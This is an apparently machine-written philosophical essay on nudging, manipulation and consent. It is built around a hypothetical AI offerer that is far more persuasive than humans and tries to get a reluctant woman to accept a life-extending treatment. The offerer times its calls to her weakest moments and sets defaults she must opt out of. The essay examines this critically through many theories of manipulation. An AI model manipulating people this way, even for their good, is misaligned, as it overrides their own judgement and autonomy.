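# Nudging and Superhuman Persuasion Toward Accepting Offered Goods

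## The offer, the refusal and the means of influence

Nudging and persuasion are ways of changing what people choose without forcing them. Since the early 2000s, economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about when a well-meaning government, employer or doctor may use them on people who would otherwise pass up something good, such as a pension plan or fruit at lunch. AI systems far more persuasive than any human would pose a harder case. Such a system could aim to help people, have something very good to offer, and be able to talk almost anyone out of refusing it.

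Suppose an agent offers Ruth, who is 70 and of sound mind, a free treatment that would give her several more decades of healthy life. The treatment is what it appears to be, with no hidden drawbacks, and Ruth understands this. She declines. The agent (the offerer) wants Ruth (the recipient) to have those decades only for her sake. It will not force her, but it would like her to change her mind.

Ruth may refuse because she dreads clinics, because she wrongly believes the extra years would be frail ones, or because she has long thought that a life should end at about the age hers is due to end. The offerer's position differs a good deal between these cases, even though her answer is the same.

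### What the offerer can still do

*For Your Own Good* (Lichtenberg, 2016) describes informing, nudging and coercing as three ways of acting for another person's good. Ruth already has the information, and the offerer has ruled out coercion, but many means of influence lie between the two.

The offerer can set the default, which is what happens if Ruth does nothing. It might book her an appointment that she can cancel, instead of waiting for her to ask for one. It can also choose how to describe the treatment. If the treatment fails in one person in ten, "ninety per cent gain decades" and "ten per cent gain nothing" are equivalent, but people often respond differently to equivalent wordings like these. This effect is known as framing.

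The offerer can also argue. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) starts from Mitchell and Douglas's definition, under which one person rationally persuades another when four conditions hold: the persuader brings about the change of attitude, does so only by giving reasons, and intends all of this, and the other person changes her attitude because she recognises some of those reasons. So if the offerer shows Ruth good evidence that treated people stay vigorous, it has rationally persuaded her if she accepts because of that evidence, but not if she accepts because of its soothing voice, however good the evidence was.

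If the argument fails, the offerer can repeat it next week or try a new one. The offerer can also tailor everything to Ruth by choosing the hour when she is least inclined to cancel things, using a comparison she will remember, and addressing the one objection she has never said aloud.

Lichtenberg retells a story that shows how much even amateurs can influence a choice by fitting the presentation to the person. The lawyer William Simon once advised Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper in her sixties charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. He explained the pros and then the cons of a plea deal, and ended by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice". Mrs. Jones, who struck Simon as someone who prized her dignity, was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations with her, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last, spent slightly longer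 on the remote chance of jail and left out the remark about justice. After hearing this version, she took the deal.

Lichtenberg concludes that in real life the line between informing people and nudging them almost always breaks down. This is right about effects, since any offer to Ruth must have some wording and order, but it does not follow that all wordings are morally alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a packed subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other. A man who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for the interview, cannot excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, the offerer must pick some wording, but picking one because Ruth cannot resist it is a further act that needs its own defence.

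None of this is coercion yet. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Someone who makes a threat proposes to make a person worse off if she does not comply, while someone who makes an offer proposes to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a baseline for "worse" and "better". Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the subject, distinguished what would normally happen from what morally ought to happen. These baselines can differ. If a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service, he makes an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second.

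The baselines are easy to apply to Ruth's case. If she refuses, she goes home to the life she would have had anyway and loses nothing she was owed. The case would be different if the offerer hinted that her ordinary care might suffer if she refused.

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. Kiener reports Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Ruth also faces a grave alternative, since she will die decades sooner if she refuses. But her offerer asks for nothing in return, whereas the millionaire exploits the mother's need, so it seems hard to call Ruth's offer coercive. A better worry is that an offerer can make refusing painful without making a threat. Kiener describes researchers in El Paso who put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight while buying food.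 One critic argues that the shame this can cause obese shoppers is a heavy enough psychological burden to make the mirrors potentially coercive. A refusal form that required Ruth to explain her decision to her grandchildren would raise the same worry.

### Nudges and libertarian paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein supplied the standard vocabulary for influence that falls between informing and forcing. In their terms, a choice architect is anyone who organises the context in which other people decide, such as a cafeteria manager or a doctor describing treatments. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defines a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a ..." without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level qualifies, but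 banning junk food does not because it forbids an option.

A few pages later, Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a factor that significantly alters the behaviour of real people even though ideally rational agents, whom they call Econs, would ignore it. This differs slightly from their first definition, which might include argument. An Econ would ignore the order of dishes on a counter but not a sound argument, so the second definition excludes argument. Sunstein has since counted reminders, warnings and disclosures of interest rates as nudges. It is clearer to reserve the word for changes in how a choice is presented, which covers defaults and framing, and to treat argument separately. Repetition fits the word least well, and in a footnote Thaler and Sunstein warn against confusing a nudge with a "noodge", Yiddish-derived slang for a persistent nag.

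Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), analyzes paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes it will do her good. Examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety and a doctor keeping a bad diagnosis from a patient to spare her.

Libertarian paternalism is milder. Its defenders want to steer people toward what is better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise with little trouble or expense. Dworkin points out that most nudges do not interfere with anyone's liberty, so "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" in the name without losing anything important. This point seems fair for a warning label, but less clearly so for a default that the offerer has chosen because it knows that Ruth never opens her post.

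In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) base their case partly on the claim that some influence is unavoidable. They imagine a cafeteria director who has learned that the order of the food affects what customers take. She can arrange it to make them best off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as fat as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Requiring everyone to make an explicit choice is also a design, and some people would rather not have to choose. This works well as an argument against the idea that an offerer could have no influence at all. It is a weaker justification for influence beyond an unavoidable default, such as a fourth conversation about the offer, which the offerer can certainly avoid.

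The standard for what makes people "better" off also differs between the two works. The 2003 article proposes measuring it "as objectively as possible", while the 2008 book aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Both connect people's good with what they would choose given complete information, unlimited powers of thought and full self-control. If Ruth refuses because she expects frailty, she would change her mind on learning the facts, and steering her toward the treatment serves an end she already has. If she refuses because she thinks seventy-odd years is the right length for a life, better information may not change her mind. An offerer who steers her anyway is replacing her judgement with its own. By the 2008 book's standard, that is no longer libertarian paternalism, even if every option stays open and she can cancel with one phone call.

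### How persuasive is "far more persuasive"?

Thaler and Sunstein wrote about human choice architects, whose best tools influence some people some of the time. "Far more persuasive than any human" could mean modestly more effective than those tools, or it could mean an unprecedented level of influence.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an early plan for tracking catastrophic risks, OpenAI rated models' persuasiveness on a scale of four levels. At the lowest, a model's output persuades about as well as a poor article. At the second, it matches ordinary human material, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical stranger. At the third, it matches the influence of a "country-wide change agent", someone able to swing elections. At the fourth, the only level OpenAI called superhuman, the model can get almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their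 own natural interest. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the framework and, in *Updating our preparedness framework*, assigned the risk to other policies, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning.

Linch (2026) sets a much lower bar in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defining "genuinely superhuman" persuasion as being meaningfully better, in several important respects, than people like Bill Clinton or Henry Kissinger at what they do best. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that present systems already beat skilled people in experiments, but Linch guesses that outside the lab they still fall somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

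In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that it would be a strange coincidence if nothing could be far more persuasive than the best humans. Charisma seems to follow a bell curve, with Bill Clinton as far out in the tail as Usain Bolt is for sprinting. If a law of nature capped running speed at 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. A lone champion suggests that the record reflects how many people there have been, rather than a natural limit. Alexander thinks an AI might go one, two or three steps beyond a Steve Jobs, but he warns against picturing instant hypnosis. His argument is a reason to doubt that Clinton marks the limit, but it doesn't estimate how far beyond him an AI could go. The comparison with running is also loose, because persuasion depends on the listener too, and Ruth may hold some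 views that no wording can shift.

The moral answer may change along this scale because Ruth's yes becomes weaker evidence that the treatment suits her. Suppose the treatment suits most people of her age, given what they care about, and is wrong for a few. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of those it suits accept a plain offer, as do 30 per cent of those it does not. A person it suits is then three times as likely to accept as a person it does not. A persuader somewhat better than the best doctor might raise the figures to 95 and 40 per cent, making acceptance slightly weaker evidence. One that could convince almost anyone of almost anything might get 99 per cent of both groups to accept. Acceptance would then carry no information about whether the treatment was right for the person who accepted, even though everyone would still be formally free to refuse.

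Skill need not work that way. An equally skilled offerer might use its skill only to explain the treatment, so well that 98 per cent of the people it suits accept it, but just 5 per cent of the others do. Its influence would then succeed because there are good reasons to accept, and fail when there are not. So how skilled an offerer is does not determine whether its influence is respectful. Greater skill widens the gap between an offerer that restrains itself and one that does not, and probably makes the two harder for Ruth to tell apart.

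### Manipulation, wrongness and consent

Suppose Ruth does change her mind. Did the offerer manipulate her? Was it wrong for the offerer to influence her as it did? Is her acceptance valid consent, of the kind that permits a doctor to go ahead? People tend to treat these as the same question, but answering one does not settle the others.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence short of force or threat that works through some defect in how a person decides, and philosophers disagree about which defect. Whether it is wrong is a separate question. *The Ethics of Manipulation* shows that if manipulation includes every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational persuasion or, perhaps, coercion. Few people would accept that, since it would condemn much ordinary charm and encouragement. Several philosophers hold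 that a nudge can be manipulative and still be justified. An offerer can also wrong someone without manipulating them. If the offerer read Ruth's private letters to find out which honest argument would reach her, the snooping would wrong her even if the argument were flawless.

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. Even a wrongful influence may leave consent valid. Kiener explains that a threat to break someone's windows unless she signs a contract is a wrongful interference but may be too slight to invalidate her signature, since she might have escaped the threat by other means or claimed compensation afterwards. By the same reasoning, a little flattery from the offerer could be a small wrong to Ruth without invalidating her consent, particularly if she had decided on other grounds. Her consent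 could also be invalid without anyone being at fault, if she had misheard what the treatment was.

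## What makes influence manipulative

Ruth has refused the treatment once. The offerer has noticed that she finds it hardest to say no on evenings when her granddaughter has just visited, so it calls her on one of them. It tells her that it hopes to change her mind, then talks about her granddaughter's wedding, which is probably fifteen years away and which Ruth is unlikely to live to see without the treatment. Ruth says yes. Everything the offerer told her was true, it wanted only her good, and the treatment would be good for her. But it chose the evening and the wedding because it predicted that they would work, and it would have chosen anything else it expected to work better.

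People would disagree about whether this well-timed phone call is manipulation. Philosophers have at least eight competing definitions of manipulation, so they can't settle the matter by appealing to one. Their stock example of a manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who deceives Othello into murdering his wife. The offerer's case is much harder to judge because the offerer tells no lies and means no harm.

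### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Everyday manipulation hardly ever bypasses a person's reason completely, as Robert Noggle points out. Noggle wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation and is himself a party to the dispute about it. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it a good deal. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason comes naturally from contrasting it with rational persuasion. Taken literally, it means producing a choice with no input from the person's deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine.

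Joseph Raz gave a looser account in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he wrote that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If any non-rational influence on deliberation perverts it, guilt trips now count as manipulation, but so does dressing up for a job interview. A good suit at an interview is very poor evidence of what a candidate is like on other days, yet it helps, and hardly anyone thinks wearing one is manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does are a similar case when they make a smoker feel a danger she already knew about.

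A defender of Raz could reply that fitting emotions are part of reasoning well, so the pictures do engage the smoker's reason. That may be true, but the defender then has to explain which emotional appeals are fitting, which is very close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. This definition fits framing effects and online targeting very well, because people rarely notice either. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds a theoretical argument for it. When influence is in plain view, it is hard to say what is wrong with it if the target goes along willingly, and it begins to look like coercion if she goes along unwillingly. Defining manipulation as hidden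 distinguishes it from both cases.

Klenk nevertheless rejects the definition, because a lot of manipulation is visible. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes a father who wants his adult child to visit. The father points out that he did all the work of raising the child, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. The child can see what he is doing, but it may work anyway. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) gives the example of a 1964 American campaign advertisement that obviously appeals to fear, showing a small girl counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion.

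Some philosophers have tried to save the idea that manipulation must be hidden by saying that the manipulator hides his intentions, though not necessarily his methods. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes no secret of wanting one.

### Trickery and pressure

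In a 1996 article, Noggle extended the idea of deception to define manipulation as the attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, but a manipulator may also try to provoke an emotion out of proportion to its object, or make someone dwell on something that hardly matters to the choice at hand. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion and a murderous rage.

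Claudia Mills put a similar idea in terms of reasons. On her account, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, because he is interested in reasons only as "causal levers". Anne Barnhill added that the target must fall short in a way that typically goes against her self-interest, or is likely to in the circumstances. Noggle and Mills judge whether an influence is manipulative by what the manipulator himself regards as a faulty belief or a bad reason, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard.

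Trickery accounts of manipulation have trouble with some domestic threats. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, imagines Mark, a dreadful cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate, so he has not tricked her. Klenk also describes a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. The voters' beliefs are not faulty either. This second case is less convincing, since one could say that the politician is a hypocrite who persuaded people rationally, but Mark's threat is a real problem for trickery accounts.

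Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King would have no difficulty with Carola. Their 1986 book on informed consent describes a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it. He could refuse, but that would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation and place them between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that resisting is overwhelmingly difficult.

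Iago is the obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation is pressure, because he puts no pressure on Othello. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that it is one way of manipulating people. Joel Rudinow had already combined deception and pressure in 1978. His final definition covers influencing someone either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and he counted pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he expects will leave the target unable to resist. This definition gets most cases right but doesn't explain why one word covers two such different things. More recent accounts are largely attempts to explain that.

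### What tricks and pressure might have in common

Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Influence tracks reasons if its success depends on there being good reasons for the choice, as when the offerer uses its skill only to explain the treatment. Gorin stresses that a manipulator need not bypass or damage anyone's rationality. The insincere politician, for example, used sound arguments, but their soundness had nothing to do with why she used them. She would presumably have argued for burning coal if the polls had pointed that way.

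It is hard to say which reasons matter. The reasons a person actually has can easily conflict with the reasons she thinks she has, and reasons of self-interest can easily conflict with moral ones. If Ruth believes that a life should end at seventy-odd, she may have a strong reason of self-interest to accept the treatment and, by her own values, a strong reason to refuse it.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) focuses on the person exerting influence rather than on the influence itself. A manipulator, in this account, chooses a method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar wants you to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether it is false. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator need not want the target to reason badly, but doesn't care how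 she reaches the answer he wants.

This account covers Mark, the politician and Iago, and it may also cover machines. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones make users buy more, or vote for a particular candidate. The algorithm doesn't intend to mislead anyone, so the older accounts barely apply to it, but it selects purely for effect. Training a system to maximise the number of people who accept an offer would almost guarantee that it is careless in Klenk's sense, however generous the offer.

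But the job candidate is careless in Klenk's sense too, since she wore the suit because suits work. Someone who puts on cheerful music to get a gloomy friend out of the house is also careless in this sense. Klenk could call these harmless cases of manipulation, but then carelessness about reasons can't be what makes the harmful cases wrong, or at least not on its own.

In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, a view he calls the Mistake Account. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, as in his 1996 article, while pressure produces akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. On this view, the father in Sunstein's example succeeds if his child goes to see him while still thinking it would be better not to.

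Not everyone who yields to pressure is akratic, though. Another of Klenk's characters, Taylor, hates drinking but lives in a hard-drinking fraternity house because he needs a cheap place to stay in an expensive city, and he drinks to keep his room. If keeping the room matters more to him than avoiding alcohol, his choice is sensible and he has made no mistake. The peer pressure still looks manipulative. Noggle could deny that it is, or he could look for some other mistake in Taylor's reasoning, but both replies are somewhat awkward.

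After enough counterexamples, one might suspect that there is no definition to find. Shlomo Cohen argues for this in a 2025 book. On his view, influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest cases, and what holds the clearest cases together is a metaphor, that of operating a person as one would a mechanism. Several features make the metaphor more apt:

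- the influencer intends to work on the person in this way
- the influence gets into her head
- it exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
- it isn't transparent
- it has effects she doesn't want
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation

None of these is necessary, and no particular combination is required.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, defend the usefulness of such concepts by pointing out that people can climb mountains even though nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being one. They also note that if manipulative acts have no element common to all of them, no single moral reason can count against them all. In practice, a cluster of features gives little help with borderline cases, where help is most needed. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about how to give AI systems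 safe motivations, expresses the wish for a notion of manipulation precise enough to withstand a system that games its specification. Cohen's account implies that ordinary usage won't supply such a notion.

### The evening call under each account

These accounts give quite different answers about the offerer's call to Ruth, and small changes to the story would alter most of them.

| Account | Is the call manipulative? | What would change the answer |
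|---|---|---|
| Raz: perverting how a person decides | Yes, if her mood does the persuading and the wedding is incidental | Ringing on an ordinary afternoon |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | Yes; Ruth knows the aim but not why the phone rang that evening | Telling her why |
| Noggle in 1996, Mills: trickery | No, if the offerer thinks the wedding deserves the weight she gives it | The offerer privately thinking it trivial |
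| Barnhill: trickery against her interest | Probably not, since accepting is good for her | A treatment that was bad for her |
| Faden, Beauchamp and King: pressure | No; refusing costs her nothing | The offerer sounding hurt |
| Gorin: failing to track reasons | Depends on who has to do the tracking | An appeal that would fall flat if the treatment didn't suit her |
| Klenk: careless influence | Yes | Mentioning the wedding because she had overlooked it |
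| Noggle in 2025: induced mistake | Only if she goes wrong on the way to yes | Her settled view of how long a life should be |
| Cohen: operating a person as a mechanism | To a fair degree | Not choosing the time by when she is weakest |

If the offerer were honest about its aim, it would not be manipulating Ruth on Belohrad's view, which requires a hidden intention. It could still be manipulating her on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view, which depends on whether she can see how the influence works. She doesn't know that the offerer tracks the evenings when she is most likely to give in.

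Gorin's account gives the offerer its most interesting defence. The offerer would not have called if the treatment had been bad for Ruth, so in one sense its influence does depend on there being good reasons to accept. But it did all of that checking before calling. If it had missed something that made the treatment wrong for Ruth in particular, she would still have said yes to the same call on the same evening. Her own judgement, which might have caught the error, played no part. It therefore seems better to require that the influence track reasons through Ruth's own judgement. Otherwise a sufficiently well-informed offerer could hypnotise her and claim to be tracking reasons.

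On the Mistake Account, whether the offerer manipulated Ruth depends on her own view of the extra years. Suppose she has always wanted them and refused only because she dreads clinics. If the thought of the wedding gives her the courage to go, she hasn't made a mistake, and has arguably stopped making one. Now suppose she thinks a life should end at about her age, still thinks so during the call, and says yes because she can't bear to disappoint anyone that evening. She is acting against her own judgement, and the offerer has manipulated her even if she turns out to enjoy all the extra years.

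Klenk's account has the odd result that two offerers could make word-for-word the same call to Ruth and only one of them would be manipulating her. If an offerer brought up the wedding because it thought Ruth had forgotten and wanted her to take it into account, it would be showing her a reason. This seems right, but it means that we can't tell from a transcript alone whether the call was manipulative. We would also have to know how the offerer chose what to say.

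Accounts of manipulation based on trickery and pressure are the least likely to count the offerer's influence as manipulative. That should be worrying, because people often resort to lies and threats when other means fail, and an offerer far more persuasive than any human would seldom need them. A definition that fits human manipulators quite well could therefore miss most of what such an offerer might do.

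### Manipulating someone for her own good

Even if the call was manipulative, it gave Ruth several more decades of healthy life, so it isn't obvious that the offerer did anything wrong. If the call was wrong, harm can't be the reason, since we are assuming it caused none. Few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. If they did, showing that nudges benefit people would have ended the long debate about whether nudges are manipulative.

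A common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Noggle's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Sunstein allows that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient who faces serious health risks. Decades of life for Ruth would also weigh heavily. But if manipulation always counts against an act, the offerer should avoid it whenever a better approach would work, and it hasn't explained why it couldn't have rung on an ordinary afternoon to talk about the wedding.

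*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes two explanations of what is wrong with manipulation. On welfarist grounds, it is bad because it replaces a person's choice about her own life, which she probably knows best, with the choice of an outsider who probably knows less. On Kantian grounds, it is wrong because it insults her dignity and fails to respect her autonomy. The welfarist explanation is a good reason to be wary of anyone who claims to be like Ruth's offerer. But it has much less force against an offerer that really does know what is good for Ruth, so the objection in her case has to rest mainly on Kantian grounds.

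Massimo Renzo has developed that answer in the most detail. He thinks manipulators exploit their victims' capacity to act for reasons rather than bypass it, by arranging things so that the victim's own deliberation produces the result the manipulator wants. Kant held that we must not treat a person's humanity merely as a means, and rational agency is central to what he meant by humanity. Manipulation uses that agency as a tool for someone else's ends.

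Renzo argues that a benevolent manipulator still imposes his own end on the other person, even though he may seem to serve only theirs. Someone who manipulates you into reaching one of your goals, he says, has made your happiness his end, but hasn't treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue your goals. Renzo writes, "I am still imposing my end on you," where the end is that you get what you want.

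Renzo's reply is persuasive if Ruth thinks her life will soon be long enough. The offerer disagrees with her about how long she should live, and it gets its way because it knew when to call. The reply is less persuasive if Ruth wants the extra years but dreads the clinic. In a similar case from Noggle, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. It would have been better if Irving had found another way, but it seems exaggerated to say that he imposed his end on her, since the decision was hers.

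In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi defends a version of the view that paternalists wrong people by substituting their own judgement for the other person's, either about which ends to pursue or about how to pursue them. His version allows some paternalistic acts to be worse than others. If the same holds for manipulation, overriding Ruth's view of how long a life should be would be a serious wrong, while getting her past her fear of the waiting room would be a fairly small one.

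In a 2005 article, Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes influence manipulative. She argues that a manipulator leaves his target a choice and normally relies on her to make it, so it is unclear how he has undermined her autonomy. She also argues that a rational, autonomous person would not want a life free of manipulation. People who are falling in love, for example, conceal things, stage things and play on each other's feelings, and few of them would prefer to court each other by exchanging evidence.

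Defenders of autonomy can answer both points. Autonomy plausibly includes being able to reach the ends one has chosen, and false beliefs or heavy pressure interfere with this even when the choice remains formally one's own. The manipulation that lovers would agree to in courtship may not be the wrongful kind. Courtship is also usually mutual, and either party can usually walk away unmoved. Ruth isn't courting the offerer, and she can't predict which evenings the offerer is weak on. Buss has shown that people can welcome some manipulation, but her example depends on a rough equality between the two sides that is missing here.

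Sophie Gibert goes further than Buss. She thinks manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer (2024) describes and replies to her examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a sweater afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping to provoke a reckless shot. A police negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. In each case, someone deliberately makes another person's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none of the three manipulators does anything wrong.

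Parmer isn't persuaded by Gibert's examples. Sales tactics and courtroom theatrics are morally controversial, so Gibert can't just rely on an intuition that they are fine. Taunts in basketball may be permissible because they belong to a competitive practice whose conventions make the game better for everyone. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for manipulating him, but nobody owes him one for locking him up either, and locking people up is still wrong without a special justification.

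Parmer also challenges Gibert on one of her own examples. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert accepts that this is wrong and explains it by a right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to grant people that right but not a right against being manipulated.

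The evening call is a harder case for Gibert than any of these, because it doesn't mislead Ruth. If the offerer learned about Ruth's evenings by listening in on her, she can object to the snooping. If she told it about them herself, Gibert must either find some other right that the call infringed or accept that the call was fine. Gibert could appeal to a right against interference with one's mind, which some philosophers defend, but a right broad enough to cover a truthful phone call would be very hard to distinguish from a right not to be manipulated. Parmer's point about conventions doesn't excuse the offerer, because Ruth never agreed to play against it.

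In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption against manipulation altogether. He argues that no feature that makes an act wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He also thinks a good human life needs manipulation as a "social lubricant" that gets people over their inhibitions and helps them cooperate and understand each other where arguments would only make things worse.

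This depends on a broad use of the word. If the offerer tells a joke to put Ruth at ease so that she can listen to something that frightens her, Cohen may count that as mild manipulation, and he is surely right that it is harmless. But his argument doesn't put the evening call in the same category. The joke helps her think about the offer, while the call comes when she is least able to. Anyone judging the two has to consider features like their effect on her thinking, whether or not both count as manipulation.

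### Four tests

In later work, Barnhill suggested that applied ethics can often proceed without an agreed definition of manipulation. One can identify the feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulative, then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Four features recur in the accounts above, and each can be turned into a question about a default, a choice of words, an argument or a reminder.

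**Is it open?** Ruth should be able to tell that the offerer is trying to influence her, what it wants her to do and how it is trying to persuade her. The evening call revealed the aim but not the method. Openness is valuable because it lets her discount what she hears, but Sunstein's father was completely open and still manipulative. Some philosophers also require that the influence still work once the offerer has disclosed it.

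**Does it track reasons?** A method of influence fails this test if it would still have got a yes from Ruth had the treatment been wrong for her, given the facts and what she cares about. Giving her clear evidence about what life is like for treated people passes, because different evidence would have led her to a different answer. Choosing the evening to make the offer fails, because she would have said yes either way. The reasons that count are ones she could recognise as her own. If the test relied on the offerer's idea of her good, any method that got her to accept a good treatment would pass.

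**Does it exploit a weakness?** Rudinow made exploiting a weakness central to his definition of manipulation, and Cohen lists it among the features that make an influence more manipulative. Weaknesses include tiredness, loneliness and a habit of deferring to doctors. An offerer can take account of a weakness without exploiting it. If Ruth dreads clinics, offering to treat her at home makes her fear matter less to the decision.

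An offerer also needs to be careful about what it calls a weakness. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, the critic Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. She argued that they had seen purchases they thought foolish and inferred that someone must have manipulated the buyers. An offerer would make the same error about Ruth's refusal if it treated her belief that a life should end at seventy-odd as a flaw in her reasoning just because it disagreed with her.

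**Can she resist it?** The patient in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example could have said no to his doctor, though it would have been awkward. How hard an influence is to resist depends on the person as well as the method, so an appeal that most people easily resist may be too much for Ruth on a bad evening. Of all the tests, this one depends most directly on the offerer's skill. A human caller trying to pick such an evening would often guess wrong.

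An influence is not manipulative merely because it is hard to resist. Someone who follows a valid proof can hardly help believing the conclusion, but nobody has wronged her. Irresistible influence is much more troubling when it also works whether or not there are good reasons to accept the offer, because the person receiving it then cannot stop an offerer that is mistaken.

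## Defaults that make acceptance automatic

So far Ruth has had to ask for the treatment. Suppose the offerer now books a nurse to give it to her at home, and sends her a letter with the date and a number to ring if she wants to cancel. She has the same two options as before, and the letter contains no new argument. But if she forgets about the letter, the nurse will come.

### Why people stay with a default

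A default can depend on a single word. A form for drivers might read "If you want to be an organ donor, please check here" or "If you don't want to be an organ donor, please check here". Lichtenberg reports that over 99 per cent of people count as donors in Austria, France and several other countries that presume consent. Among countries where people must sign up, the figure ranges from 4.25 per cent in Denmark to 27.5 per cent in the Netherlands. These countries differ in other ways too, so an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein is better evidence. They found that 82 per cent of participants stayed on as donors when they had to opt out, 42 per cent signed up when they had to opt in, and 79 per cent agreed when the form had no default and they had to answer.

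Defaults seem to work through three channels, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call endorsement, ease and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Endorsement means that people take the default as advice, so Ruth may infer from the booking that the offerer thinks she should have the treatment. Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. To cancel, Ruth would have to make a phone call and, probably more important, make up her mind. Endowment means that people treat the default as what they already have and judge the alternative against it. Losses tend to weigh more than equal gains, so cancelling may feel to Ruth like giving up decades, whereas never asking for them would have felt like just going without.

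Of the three, only endorsement gives Ruth any information about whether she should have the treatment. The length of the queue on the cancellation line is irrelevant to that decision, and endowment makes the same decades look more valuable without giving her any information about them.

### How strong the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out defaults with opt-in ones. On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Where people faced a yes-or-no choice, it raised acceptance by about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely, and chance explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. The opt-out default clearly raised uptake in 46 studies, had no clear effect in 10, and lowered uptake in 2.

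To explain the rest, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each study's design was likely to activate each channel. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. Effort may still matter, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, whereas governments and companies vary it widely. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

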